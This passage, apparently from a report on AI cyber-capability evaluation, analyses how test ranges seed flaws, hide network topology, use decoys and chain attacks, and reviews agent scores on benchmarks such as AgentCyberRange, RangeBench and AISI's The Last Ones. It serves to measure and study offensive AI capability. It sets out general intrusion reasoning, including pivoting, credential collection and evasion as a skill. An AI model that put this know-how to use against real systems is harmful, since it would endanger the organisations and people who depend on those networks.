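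The fourth step is easy to neglect because the builders know where the flaw is, so it will seem more obvious to them than it is. Liu and colleagues exclude any flaw that requires knowledge an outsider couldn't get, such as one that only responds to private names in the source code. One of HPTSA's 14 flaws shows why this rule is useful. The flaw, in a ticketing system called alf.io, was behind an endpoint that neither the website nor the public documentation mentioned, and the agents never found it. It's hard to know what to conclude from that failure. But alf.io is open source, so a determined attacker could read the code. The rule makes a test fairer but leaves out some flaws that real attackers could find.

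The last step protects the test in two ways. If removing the check breaks the tracking page, an agent may be unable to reach the flaw, or it may notice that something is broken and investigate the right page for a reason that wouldn't exist in a real system.

Seeding in open-source software has another weakness. Anyone can download the original WordPress, so an agent that obtains the modified code could compare the two and see the missing lines. AgentCyberRange guards against this by withholding the source code from the agents and accepting only attacks that work from outside. The ordering company's gateway is safer in this respect because it has no public original to compare it with.

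### What the agents found

GPT-5.5 did best of the six models Liu and colleagues tested. Given only the address of each application, it found and exploited an average of 16.1% of the 110 vulnerabilities per run, and 31 different ones (28.2%) across three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14.5% per run and reached 26.4% across three runs. Kimi 2.6 had the lowest scores, at 3.0% and 8.2%.

The difference between the average and the three-run total shows how much luck is involved. Of the 31 vulnerabilities GPT-5.5 found, only 17 turned up in more than one run. The average is a better guide to what one attempt will achieve, but the total is probably a better measure of the threat, since an attacker can try again.

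Most failures happened because the agents never reached the vulnerable part of the application. The researchers measured each flaw's depth as the number of interactions needed to get from the starting address to the vulnerable endpoint. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws at depth 2 but only 11% at depth 6. Agents tended to stay on surface pages and common routes. In the gateway example, an agent that doesn't place an order never receives a tracking code, so it cannot find the flaw however much it knows about logins.

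The results with hints support the same explanation, at least for the strongest model. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which addresses were vulnerable, its average rose from 16.1% to 32.1%. Adding the type of each vulnerability raised it only to 33.0%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two hints helped about equally, raising its average from 8.2% to 14.5% and then to 20.6%. Weaker models seem to have trouble with the attack itself as well as the search.

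The effect of depth is less certain than it appears from these figures, because flaws deep in an application may also be of harder kinds. Builders could test the effect of depth by planting the same flaw at several depths. Seeding has an advantage here because builders can't choose where natural flaws occur.

The published scores also combine the zero-days, one-days and seeded flaws, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 did worse on the flaws it couldn't have read about. That comparison would be the most useful one for judging contamination. If most of its 31 successes were one-days, the result would be much weaker evidence of discovery.

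These scores are somewhat dated because GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 have come out since. Given their results on exploitation benchmarks, these models would probably score higher.

The agents also found valid flaws that weren't on the list. Some were old, published vulnerabilities that the researchers hadn't catalogued. Others were new, including one that GPT-5.5 found in ComfyUI, which has more than 115,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A workflow could write files outside the intended folder, which might let an attacker take control of the service. Unlisted flaws don't count towards the main score, because the verifier only accepts listed ones. Some ranges avoid this problem by planting nothing and scoring agents only on the access they gain.

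### Choosing between kinds of flaw

Instead of seeding a flaw, builders can port one, which means copying the mistake behind a published vulnerability into a different program. At the ordering company, they might recreate in the gateway an error once reported in another login system. They can also use a real flaw, either one they have found but not published, or one that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, as in the newer set of V8 vulnerabilities.

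| | Realism | Shelf life | Risk of leakage | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Depends on the builders' judgement | Long, if the builders keep it private | Low at first, but comparison with public code can reveal it | None for the planted flaw |
| Ported | The mistake is real, but its setting is not | Fairly long | Moderate, since the model may recognise the original | None, if the original is already public |
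| Real but withheld | High | Short, because the builders should report it | Low until someone publishes it | Strong |
| Freshly published | High | Until the next models' training data catches up | Low without internet access, high with it | None, since the vendor already knows |

The main objection to seeded flaws is that they may be unrealistic. Removing a single check produces a mistake in one place, whereas some real vulnerabilities only appear when two components were written with different assumptions about each other. Builders are also likely to plant the kinds of flaw they already know how to find. If models are better at those kinds, a test made entirely of seeded flaws will exaggerate their ability. The objection is weaker for web applications, where missing checks are a common cause of real vulnerabilities, than for an engine like V8, where the hardest flaws involve how it optimises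 code while the code runs.

Ported flaws avoid some of this, because a real developer once made the same mistake. But Astra used a V8 flaw it remembered, which shows that models can recall published vulnerabilities in enough detail to exploit them. A port that stays close to the original may therefore test whether a model recognizes a known flaw more than whether it can discover a new one.

Using recently published flaws is the simplest way to check for contamination, but a set from the summer of 2026 that is new to Astra may be useless for a model trained a year later. Such a set also makes it harder to compare models, because a flaw can be in one model's training data but not another's. And an agent with internet access can look the flaw up, whatever its training data contains.

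For a range that has to last, seeded flaws in privately written software seem the best choice, with a small, regularly replaced set of real flaws as a check. If a model does far better on the seeded flaws than on the recent real ones, the seeded flaws are probably too easy.

Withheld flaws raise an ethical problem that the other kinds mostly avoid. Keeping a real vulnerability secret preserves the test but leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. Liu and colleagues reported their zero-days before using them. In some cases they waited for the fix and included the flaw as a one-day with no public exploit material. The test loses some novelty, but a model still can't copy an existing attack. However, the researchers have published their complete dataset, so future models may learn about these flaws from the benchmark itself.

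Builders who plant flaws in real software still have a duty to disclose any other vulnerabilities the agents find in it. The ComfyUI flaw and the two V8 flaws all came from tests meant to measure something else. Before the first run, builders who use real applications therefore need a plan for reporting vulnerabilities and people with time to check the agents' claimed findings.

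## Hiding the network: unknown topology, microservices and unfamiliar authentication

An agent that can exploit the flaw in the ordering company's gateway may still never find the gateway. The difficulty of the search depends on how much of the network the builders reveal, how its services trust each other, and whether the agent recognises the software that checks logins.

### What "unknown topology" means

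We can describe a range as a directed graph. Each node is a service, such as the shop's web server or the database, and an arrow from one service to another means that the first can open a connection to the second. The arrows need a direction because firewalls often allow connections only one way. For example, the orders service can open a connection to the database, but the database may be unable to open one to the orders service.

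At any moment the agent controls some positions in this graph, starting with only its own machine, outside the company's network. The agent can reach a service if an arrow leads there from a position it controls, and it knows about the service once it has looked. The topology is unknown if the agent starts without a list of the nodes and arrows and has to learn them from what it can see from its current positions.

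An action can enlarge the agent's view in several ways:

- A scan finds services that the agent could already reach but didn't know about.
- Taking control of a machine or account adds a position, along with all the arrows that lead from it.
- A file on a controlled machine may contain the address of a service that the agent can't reach yet.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called NetSecGame that works this way. At each step, the agent sees lists of the networks, hosts, services, data and blocked connections it has discovered, and of the hosts it controls. It can only act on items already on these lists. The scenario has just 11 hosts but about 8 × 10^17 possible situations. This estimate multiplies 3^11 (each host is unknown, known or controlled) by 2^42 (42 other items, such as services and firewall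 blocks, each present or absent).

Emulated networks are harder than NetSecGame in that the agent writes its own commands, and it can easily spend an hour on an address where there is no machine. NetSecGame has a fixed catalogue of 1,034 possible actions, and the researchers assume that between 10 and 100 are valid at a typical step.

### Counting the search in the ordering company

Suppose each of the company's 20 hosts runs five services. Of these 100 candidates, the planted route uses only four: the shop, the gateway, the orders service and the database. Suppose also that outsiders can reach the whole public zone, the shop forwards requests to the service zone, and the orders service can connect to the whole data zone.

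If only one of the *n* services the agent can reach is useful, and the agent examines them in random order, it will find the useful one after examining (*n* + 1)/2 services on average.

| Stage | Where the agent searches | Candidates | Average number examined | Average without the 16 decoy hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the network | Public zone | 20 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Through the shop | Service zone | 60 | 30.5 | 5.5 |
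| With a customer account | Service zone again, except the gateway | 59 | 30 | 5 |
| From the orders service | Data zone | 20 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Total | | | 81.5 | 16.5 |

The decoys make the search about five times as long. If it takes five commands to examine each service, the agent needs about 400 steps with the decoys and about 80 without them. Liu and colleagues allow 500 steps for a whole network attack, so an agent that spent 400 of them searching would have only about 100 left for the attack itself.

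The agent searches the service zone twice, first anonymously and then with a customer account, because a service that refused an anonymous caller may answer a customer.

Zones shorten the search but leave the agent fewer alternatives when it misses a flaw. On a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, all 100 services would be candidates at the first stage and nearly all of them at each later stage. The agent would examine 199 on average, more than twice as many as with zones. But if the agent misses the flaw in the gateway of a zoned network, it never sees the data zone, while on a flat network it could try something else.

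Real agents don't search at random, and a good attacker would examine a host named "orders" before a printer. But the calculation is too generous to the agent in assuming that it recognises the useful service as soon as it examines it, because a service with an undiscovered flaw usually looks just like one without.

Decoys lengthen the search only if they are plausible. In one run, GPT-5.5 quickly dismissed several of the exposed services, including an empty data cache. Builders therefore need to give decoys realistic content. Most decoys are ordinary machines that lead nowhere, unlike honeypots, which are designed to attract attackers and expose them.

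### How much a map helps

The eight networks in AgentCyberRange contain 156 hosts, of which 43 are on the planted routes and 113 are decoys. Each network has three to seven isolated subnets, and only a few "pivot" hosts connect to more than one. An agent has to take over a pivot host to see what lies beyond it. In one run, GPT-5.5 broke into an exposed reporting application, used it to reach a second subnet, took over a website there, and used that site to scan a third subnet.

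Liu and colleagues ran each network at the three levels of information described earlier. Even at the hardest level, the agent learns from the prompt that more hosts lie behind the entry points, that some entry points may be decoys, and that taking over many hosts counts for more than full control of one. A real attacker would have to guess some of this. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a similar starting condition, in which the agent receives only an entry point and objectives. The topology AgentCyberRange adds at the middle level consists of the subnets and pivot hosts.

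Only the information in the prompt changes between levels, so we can compare them to measure how much not knowing the network hurts a model's performance. The table shows each model's average success rate over three runs.

| Model | Entry points only | Topology added | Weaknesses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
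| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The topology made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 gained less than one point, and the average across all six models fell slightly, from 14.8% to 13.9%. Adding the weaknesses helped every model and raised the average to 23.0%. (The figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs that ended because the model refused to continue, so its results are less reliable.)

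The percentages don't quite match the description of the networks. The planted routes contain 43 hosts, but no whole number out of 43 gives 31.7%. Thirteen out of 41 does, and the other single-run and best-of-three scores also fit a total of 41. Perhaps the scoring left out two hosts. The difference is small, since 13 out of 43 would still be 30.2%.

If there were 41 targets, GPT-5.5 had 123 chances at each hint level over its three runs. It succeeded 39 times with no hints, 40 times when given the topology and 57 times when given the weaknesses.

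An unknown network can still hinder an agent even if a map helps little, because the map shows the subnets and how they connect but doesn't identify the decoys. In the ordering company, a map like this would save an agent some scanning, which is quick and which agents can do themselves, but the agent would still have to work out which of the 100 services are worth attacking. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas experienced human testers choose their targets by what each host exposes and where it might lead.

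A map of the inner subnets also doesn't help an agent that can't get past the first host. The best agents took over nearly everything in some networks but made no progress beyond the entry point in others.

The results are also noisy. Receiving the topology barely improved GPT-5.5's average score over three runs, although its single-run score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%. With so few runs, we can't rule out an effect of several points in either direction. The time limit also complicates the results for slower models. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes with no hints, close to the two-hour maximum, so its score probably depends partly on speed.

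GPT-5.5's 14-point gain at the last level is hard to attribute to one cause, because naming a weakness on a host reveals both that the host is worth attacking and how to attack it. A fourth level could separate these two effects by marking the hosts on the route without describing their weaknesses. The main obstacle would be decoys if most of the gain appeared at that level, and finding flaws if it appeared only when the agent learned the weaknesses.

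On AgentCyberRange's web applications, GPT-5.5's score doubled when it was told which addresses were vulnerable. Together, the two tracks suggest that knowing where the flaws are helps much more than knowing how the network is laid out.

But GPT-5.5 still failed at more than half of the targets when it had all the hints. Those failures must have other causes, such as difficulty carrying out an attack or connecting one step to the next.

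### The same network with new addresses

A much smaller change can also make a network unfamiliar. Ondřej and colleagues kept everything about their simulated company the same except the addresses of its hosts and subnets. The attacker starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to get into the server subnet, find the right data and send it to an outside machine. The researchers trained agents on five versions of the network and tested them on a sixth.

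Ondřej and colleagues report these success rates on the sixth version:

- 95% for an agent based on a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had no training on the task
- 66% for a learning agent that replaces addresses with descriptions such as "a host with this service open"
- 40% for an agent using a method called MAML, which prepares it to adapt quickly and which allowed it 150 practice attempts on the new network
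- 6% for an agent that picks valid actions at random
- 0% for a conventional learning agent called DDQN

According to the paper, DDQN had won every game on the five training networks. The researchers attribute its collapse to how it converts a text description of the network into numbers. Two descriptions that differ only in their addresses produce very different numbers, so the agent fails to recognise a situation it has already learned to handle.

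That explanation is plausible, but other results in the paper don't fit it well. A later section puts DDQN's success rate on a familiar network at zero, which contradicts the 100% in training. DQN, a simpler learning agent with no addresses in its input, succeeded 25 to 35% of the time when trained and tested on a single network, but only 2 to 3% of the time on the new version. Memorised addresses can't explain that drop, so the training procedure may also be at fault.

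The language model's result is easier to interpret because all six versions were equally new to it, and changing the addresses didn't stop it from reasoning about what each host was for. Twelve of its 13 failures came from repeated invalid actions. Like the small effect of the map in AgentCyberRange, this suggests that an unfamiliar layout isn't a serious obstacle for language models. But the evidence is limited to one scenario and one unseen set of addresses, and the network's structure never changed. As in other simulations, the agent never had to discover how to exploit anything.

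The study suggests an easy check for range builders when an agent has trained on a range or a model may have read about it. They can change the addresses and host names and run the test again. A large drop in the score would suggest that the agent had memorised details of the old version. A steady score would be weaker evidence that it had not, because an agent could remember the route and recognise it under new names.

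### What microservices add

In a microservice network, an application consists of many small services that call one another. The ordering company might replace its orders service with separate services for baskets, stock, payments, invoices and deliveries. An attacker then has more places to search and more connections to understand. Ten services have up to 90 one-way connections between them, and the 60 in the company's service zone have up to 3,540. A firewall may block most of these, but the agent doesn't know which.

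Each service also needs a rule for when to trust requests from the others. Suppose a customer asks to see an invoice. The gateway checks who the customer is, then passes the request and the customer's identity to the invoice service. If the invoice service accepts any identity sent from inside the network, an attacker who controls any internal service may be able to impersonate any customer. If it instead requires proof that the identity came from the gateway, the attacker also has to obtain or forge that proof.

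We can therefore think of identity as a second graph laid over the network. Its nodes include customers, administrators and the accounts that services use, and its arrows lead from each identity to the services that accept it. To use a protected service, an attacker needs both a network connection to it from a position they control and an identity that it accepts.

In the running example, an attacker needs both a connection to the database and a valid credential. An attacker outside the network can't use a stolen database credential, because no connection leads from outside to the database. An attacker who controls some other machine in the data zone may have a connection but no valid credential. Control of the orders service provides both, which is why the planted route goes through it.

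A map of the network doesn't show this second graph. In one of AgentCyberRange's networks, the route runs through an internal wiki that yields a credential for the company's code repository. An agent could know the address of every machine and still not know that the wiki leads to the repository. A range could test how much this matters by giving some agents the network map, others a map of the identities, and a third group both.

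Having many microservices doesn't always make a range harder to attack. Developers often build many services from the same template, so a mistake in the template can appear in all of them. But taking over one small service may give an attacker very little, because it may have few privileges. Range builders can therefore adjust the difficulty in either direction.

### What an unfamiliar authentication layer adds

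The ordering company wrote its own login gateway, so an agent has to infer the gateway's rules from its responses. If the company had used a common login product, the agent could have identified it from the login page and started with information from its training data, which includes manuals, default settings and reports of past vulnerabilities for such products.

The agent experiments by sending requests that differ in one respect and comparing the responses. It might learn that the gateway treats an expired code differently from an invented one, which shows that the gateway recognises the expired code. The agent can then guess how the gateway tells codes apart and test that guess with another request.

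The number of possible experiments doubles with each yes-or-no condition that affects the response to a request. Four conditions, such as the kind of code and whether it has expired, give 16 combinations. An agent that starts from a working request and changes one condition at a time needs only five requests, including the first, but it will miss any flaw that appears only when two conditions change together. The planted flaw in the gateway is easy to find this way, because the agent only has to use a valid tracking code on a different page.

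Public evidence on this ability is thin. No published range for testing AI attackers appears to centre on microservices or on a login system that its builders wrote themselves, although private tests may do so. A few come close in one respect or another:

- *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes a challenge with a custom communication protocol. It also involves extracting and analysing a compiled program, which isn't possible with the company's gateway.
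- Zero Energy, the AISI range, has three separate Windows identity domains (for the corporate network, management and research) and single sign-on, as Help Net Security reports. That makes for a complicated identity graph, but the authentication system is one of the best documented in the world.
- Immersive Labs' *Dynamic Threat Ranges Catalog* lists a fictional bank with a microservice back end. It trains human developers to find and repair reported flaws in the code, so it says little about AI attackers.

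AgentCyberRange doesn't fill the gap either, since Liu and colleagues left out attacks on Windows domains and cloud identity systems. Evidence on large segmented networks of any kind is also fairly recent. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that earlier tests of AI attack tools used single hosts, flat networks, narrow tasks or simulations. Its own test used part of a network from a large defence exercise, with 46 machines in four compartments.

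We therefore can't say how much an unfamiliar login system slows down a current model. Following the logic of the address study, builders could test this by taking an open-source login product and changing its name, page addresses and error messages while leaving its behaviour alone. Any difference in the agent's success rate between the two versions would then mostly reflect whether it recognised the product. Putting the same flaw into a well-known product and a home-made gateway would be a weaker test, because the two would differ in many other ways. A strong model might still recognise the disguised product by its behaviour, so the experiment could underestimate the effect.

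### Building new networks from attack trees

New addresses and names may not be enough for a range that has to stay unfamiliar. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the benchmark behind the 59% average that GPT-6 Astra achieved on complete attack workflows, uses a new network for each scenario. The designers work in four stages:

1. They study real intrusions in detail.
2. They extract the decisions the attackers made, along with the constraints and conditions they faced.
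3. They turn these into an attack tree.
4. They build a new environment in which the tree applies.

An attack tree has the attacker's objective at the top and the ways of achieving it below, each with its own requirements. For the ordering company, the objective is to read the marker in the database, which requires a connection to the database and a credential that it accepts. Control of the orders service satisfies both requirements, and gaining that control requires a customer account. Irregular annotates each node with the abilities it requires and the features of the environment it depends on.

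Because the tree is separate from the network, builders can keep the logic of an attack and change almost everything else. They could move the database credential from the orders service to a backup server, add a zone, or replace the shop with a booking site. If an agent succeeds on one version and fails on another, builders can look up which requirements changed.

CyScenarioBench also tests agents at three scales. A task covers a single skill, a path covers one branch of the tree, and a campaign covers a full attack with several possible routes. An agent that passes the tasks but fails the path made from them has the individual skills but can't combine them. Separate results at each scale make failures easier to interpret than a single score for the whole network would.

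Some scenarios extend the identity graph beyond the network. An agent may have to extract a login credential from a recording of a simulated meeting, or persuade a simulated employee to help. A network scan wouldn't reveal either possibility.

Basing the trees on real incidents makes the attacks realistic, but it limits how new they are. A model may have read public reports of the same intrusions, so it could know the general plan even if it has never seen the network. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check how much the environments differ or whether the decoys are convincing. In September 2026 Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark. We can't tell from that comparison whether the newer model was better at exploring unfamiliar networks or at carrying out the attacks after exploring them.

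## Chaining one finding into the next step of an attack

An agent that breaks the ordering company's gateway gets an ordinary customer account, which can't open the database. The account helps only if the agent can use it to gain greater access. To test whether a model can do this, builders need a range in which each step after the first depends on an earlier one.

### What a step requires and what it yields

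We can describe each step of an attack by what the attacker needs beforehand and what they gain. Let *S* be everything an attacker has at some moment: the machines and accounts they control, the services they can reach, and the credentials and information they have collected. A step *a* has a set of requirements *R*(*a*) and a yield *Y*(*a*). The attacker can attempt the step if *S* contains everything in *R*(*a*). If the step succeeds, *S* grows to include *Y*(*a*). The steps form a chain if each one after the first requires something the attacker has only because of an earlier step.

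| Step in the ordering company | Requires | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the gateway | The shop's address | A connection to the gateway and, after placing an order, a tracking code |
| 2. Use the gateway's flaw | That connection and the tracking code | An ordinary account |
| 3. Use the flaw in the orders service | The account | Control of the orders service |
| 4. Read the marker | A connection to the database and a credential it accepts | The objective |

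The table leaves out some work between steps 3 and 4. Once the agent controls the orders service, it can connect to the database immediately, but it still has to find the credential.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the requirements into two kinds. A capability dependency concerns what the attacker can do. For example, an attack that only lets the agent read files can't support a next attack that requires running commands. A runtime dependency concerns whether the attack works from the agent's new position. An exploit may work from the agent's own machine, which has all its tools, but fail from the orders service because a tool is missing there or a firewall blocks the reply.

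Builders can often check capability dependencies on paper. Many runtime dependencies only appear when someone carries out the whole attack.

### Building chains from separate vulnerabilities

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, used this distinction to build ranges automatically. Public collections already contain hundreds of vulnerable programs, each packaged to run by itself. RangeFactory is a system of AI agents that joins these packages into networks. It works in three stages:

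1. **Describe each vulnerability.** Agents attacked 257 packaged vulnerabilities and then tested what each successful attack made possible, such as running commands, reading files or reaching another part of the network. This produced 239 reusable units.
2. **Combine them.** The system had five network designs in four sizes, each with three layers and room for one vulnerability per layer. It considered 23,789 ways of filling these places and rejected all but 1,840, because some capability or known runtime requirement was missing.
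3. **Attack the result.** An agent with instructions for each exploit tried to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 1,148 ranges, which contain 287 different chains, each in four sizes of network.

In the first stage, only capabilities that an agent has demonstrated count, and each belongs to a particular account on a particular machine. Running commands on a machine doesn't count as having the credentials stored there.

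To see which checks mattered, the researchers compared four ways of choosing vulnerabilities, with 200 proposed ranges for each. When they chose at random, an agent could complete the attack in 4% of the ranges. This rose to 13.5% when they matched vulnerabilities by their public descriptions, 43.5% when they matched them by demonstrated capabilities, and 60% when they also checked known runtime requirements.

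In all four groups, at least 88% of the networks started up correctly, so starting up correctly is very weak evidence that a network contains a working attack chain. Even in the best group, 190 of the 200 networks started up correctly, but the agent completed only 120 attacks. Builders who checked only the machines would have accepted 70 ranges with no demonstrated route. Some of the rejected ranges may still have been usable, since a stronger model completed 12 of the 150 it retried.

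The 1,148 ranges form a benchmark called RangeBench. All its vulnerabilities were already public, some since 2010, so it tests how well agents connect known attacks and provides little evidence of how well they find zero-days. The checking process shows only that one route to the objective exists. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out others, so an agent may sometimes reach the objective without following the intended chain.

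### How failures add up

Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the four steps in the ordering company attack 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the agent can retry each step once, and the retry is also independent, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.2² = 0.04. It then completes the attack with probability 0.96⁴, or about 0.85.

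One retry per step would therefore double the chance of completing the attack if the two attempts were independent, but they usually aren't. If an agent fails because it has misunderstood how the gateway works, it will probably make the same mistake again. If half of its failures are of this kind and the rest are bad luck, one retry raises the success rate at each step from 80% to about 89%, and the chance of completing the attack to 0.62. If every failure comes from a lasting misunderstanding, the retry adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.41.

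Jiang and colleagues have some evidence on this from building their ranges. In the best group of 200 ranges, the checking agent completed 89 attacks on its first attempt and failed on 77 because of mistakes in the attack. That is a success rate of 54%, excluding ranges where the chain itself was at fault. At that rate, independent second attempts would have completed about 41 of the 77. Given 100 more turns, the agent completed 14 without advice and 31 with a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The extra turns were only a third of the original limit, which may partly explain why both results were below 41. But the number of turns was the same in both cases, so the difference between 14 and 31 must come mostly from the diagnosis.

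Independence can fail in other ways too. An unsuccessful exploit may crash the service and make every later attempt impossible. Time spent retrying step 2 also leaves less time for step 4. But success can make later steps easier, for example when a password found on one machine also works on the next.

### How far agents get in RangeBench

Jiang and colleagues tested four models on RangeBench, with one run per range under each condition and a limit of 300 turns and one hour. The table shows how often each model took the first, second and third targets when it had the most help, including the names of the vulnerable services and their published flaws. For the last three models, the figure for the second target is calculated from their average progress along the chain.

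| Model | First target | Second target | Third target | Third target if every step were independent and as hard as the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% | 9% |

Of the runs that took the first target, between 24.5% (Kimi K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed to finish the attack. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". Even so, agents appear to be better at continuing an attack than at starting one. Kimi K3 took the first target in 74% of its runs, the second in 87% of the runs that had taken the first, and the third in 87% of the runs that had taken the second. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6-Luna were 44%, 70% and 76%. All four models finished more often than they would have if the steps had been independent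 and equally hard.

One likely reason is that some problems affect a whole run. For example, refusals count as failures, and a model that refuses to attack will probably do so at the start. In the runs that reach the second target, then, the model is cooperating and using its tools properly. The vulnerabilities in the inner layers may also be easier.

The gap is therefore roughly as large as we would expect when agents have two more opportunities to fail. The success rate at the entry point overstates the success rate for the whole attack, but the gap doesn't show that chaining requires a separate skill. A better test would start some agents at the second target, with the first already under their control, and compare them with agents that had to take the first target themselves.

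The time limit makes the later steps look harder than they are. In the largest networks, with about 50 visible nodes, the median run took 57 minutes for Kimi K3 and 60 minutes for GLM-5.2, so many runs must have been close to the limit. Success rates were roughly 10 percentage points lower than in networks of about seven nodes, and agents made 51 to 74% more tool calls. Agents spent much of this extra effort on machines unrelated to the attack, even though they had been told which services to target.

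### Taking a machine without collecting what it holds

A chain can also break even when every individual attack has worked. Liu and colleagues list failures in multi-step chains among the main weaknesses of the agents they tested on AgentCyberRange. This could happen, for example, in the network where an internal wiki leads to the code repository, because an agent could search the source code for a new vulnerability.

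Suppose an agent takes control of the wiki server and immediately starts scanning for more machines. It has done the technically difficult part, but because it didn't search the wiki, it doesn't get the credential it needs to see the source code and find the vulnerability. The agent may not notice the mistake, because it controls a new machine and the scan may turn up plenty of other hosts.

A model could be excellent at finding bugs in code and still fail here because it didn't read the wiki, and better exploitation skills wouldn't help.

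Scores can hide this kind of failure. If testers count only the machines an agent controls, the agent gets the same credit for taking over the wiki whether or not it reads the pages. A separate checkpoint for using the credential would show the difference.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's The Last Ones is a 32-step attack, much longer than RangeBench's three-target chains. It crosses four subnets with about 20 hosts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the attack begins with reconnaissance and a web application, then moves on to stolen credentials and lateral movement. Later steps include reverse-engineering a compiled program, compromising the system that builds and releases the company's software, and removing data.

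AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. A newer version of the same model did better in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The figures for Kimi K3 and the leading American models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

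| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | — | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The two measures can give different impressions because completed runs raise the average. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3 has a higher average than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, only because one Kimi K3 run completed the attack. Its nine unfinished runs averaged about 15.

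The average number of steps completed is useful for comparing models that never finish, since they would all score zero on completions. But TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so going from step 16 to step 22 may be a bigger improvement than going from step 5 to step 11.

The results fit this description. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96% of the time and complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that its failures came mostly late in the chain, though ten runs provide only weak evidence.

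Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as two complete attacks in ten attempts. AISI's May post gives three in ten. Both totals are out of ten, so AISI can't simply have added runs to the first set. It may have run a new set of ten, perhaps with a different model version or setup, but the May post doesn't explain the change.

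The difference between two and three completed runs in ten is too small to need much explanation. A model that completes the range 25% of the time has a 28% chance of finishing exactly two runs in ten and a 25% chance of finishing exactly three. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparing GPT-5.5 with the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts both at around 22.

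Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. Neither GPT-5.5 in its first test nor the first version of Mythos Preview completed it. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

A chain of seven steps can therefore be harder than one of 32, depending on how the builders divide the work and what each step requires. A failure early in a chain also leaves every later step untested. AISI says that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure is almost no evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

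### Is chaining a separate skill?

The best evidence that chaining might be a separate skill comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two models do about equally well at all four difficulty levels on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. If chaining required only those skills, the models should get about equally far in a range. But on the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

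GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it is worse at planning and keeping track of a long attack, or because it lacks some skill that the next steps require and the short tasks don't test. AISI says that the record of progress alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it considers its ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them. Starting GLM-5.2 at step 12, with everything the earlier steps yield, would help to settle this. If it still stalled, the problem would be the step itself.

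Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern in CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early attack but didn't finish any of the scenarios.

GPT-6 Astra is much stronger, but its results also show a gap between single skills and complete attacks. Irregular measured an average success rate of 100% on short challenges in network attacks and in vulnerability research and exploitation, while Astra's success rate on CyScenarioBench's complete workflows was 59%. Weakness at evading detection may explain some of this gap, because Astra succeeded in only 52% of the short challenges on that skill. In a scenario that requires evasion, this weakness would limit the model's success even if it did everything else well. Testers therefore need short tests of every skill a chain uses before they can attribute the rest of the gap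 to chaining.

### How much the scaffold contributes

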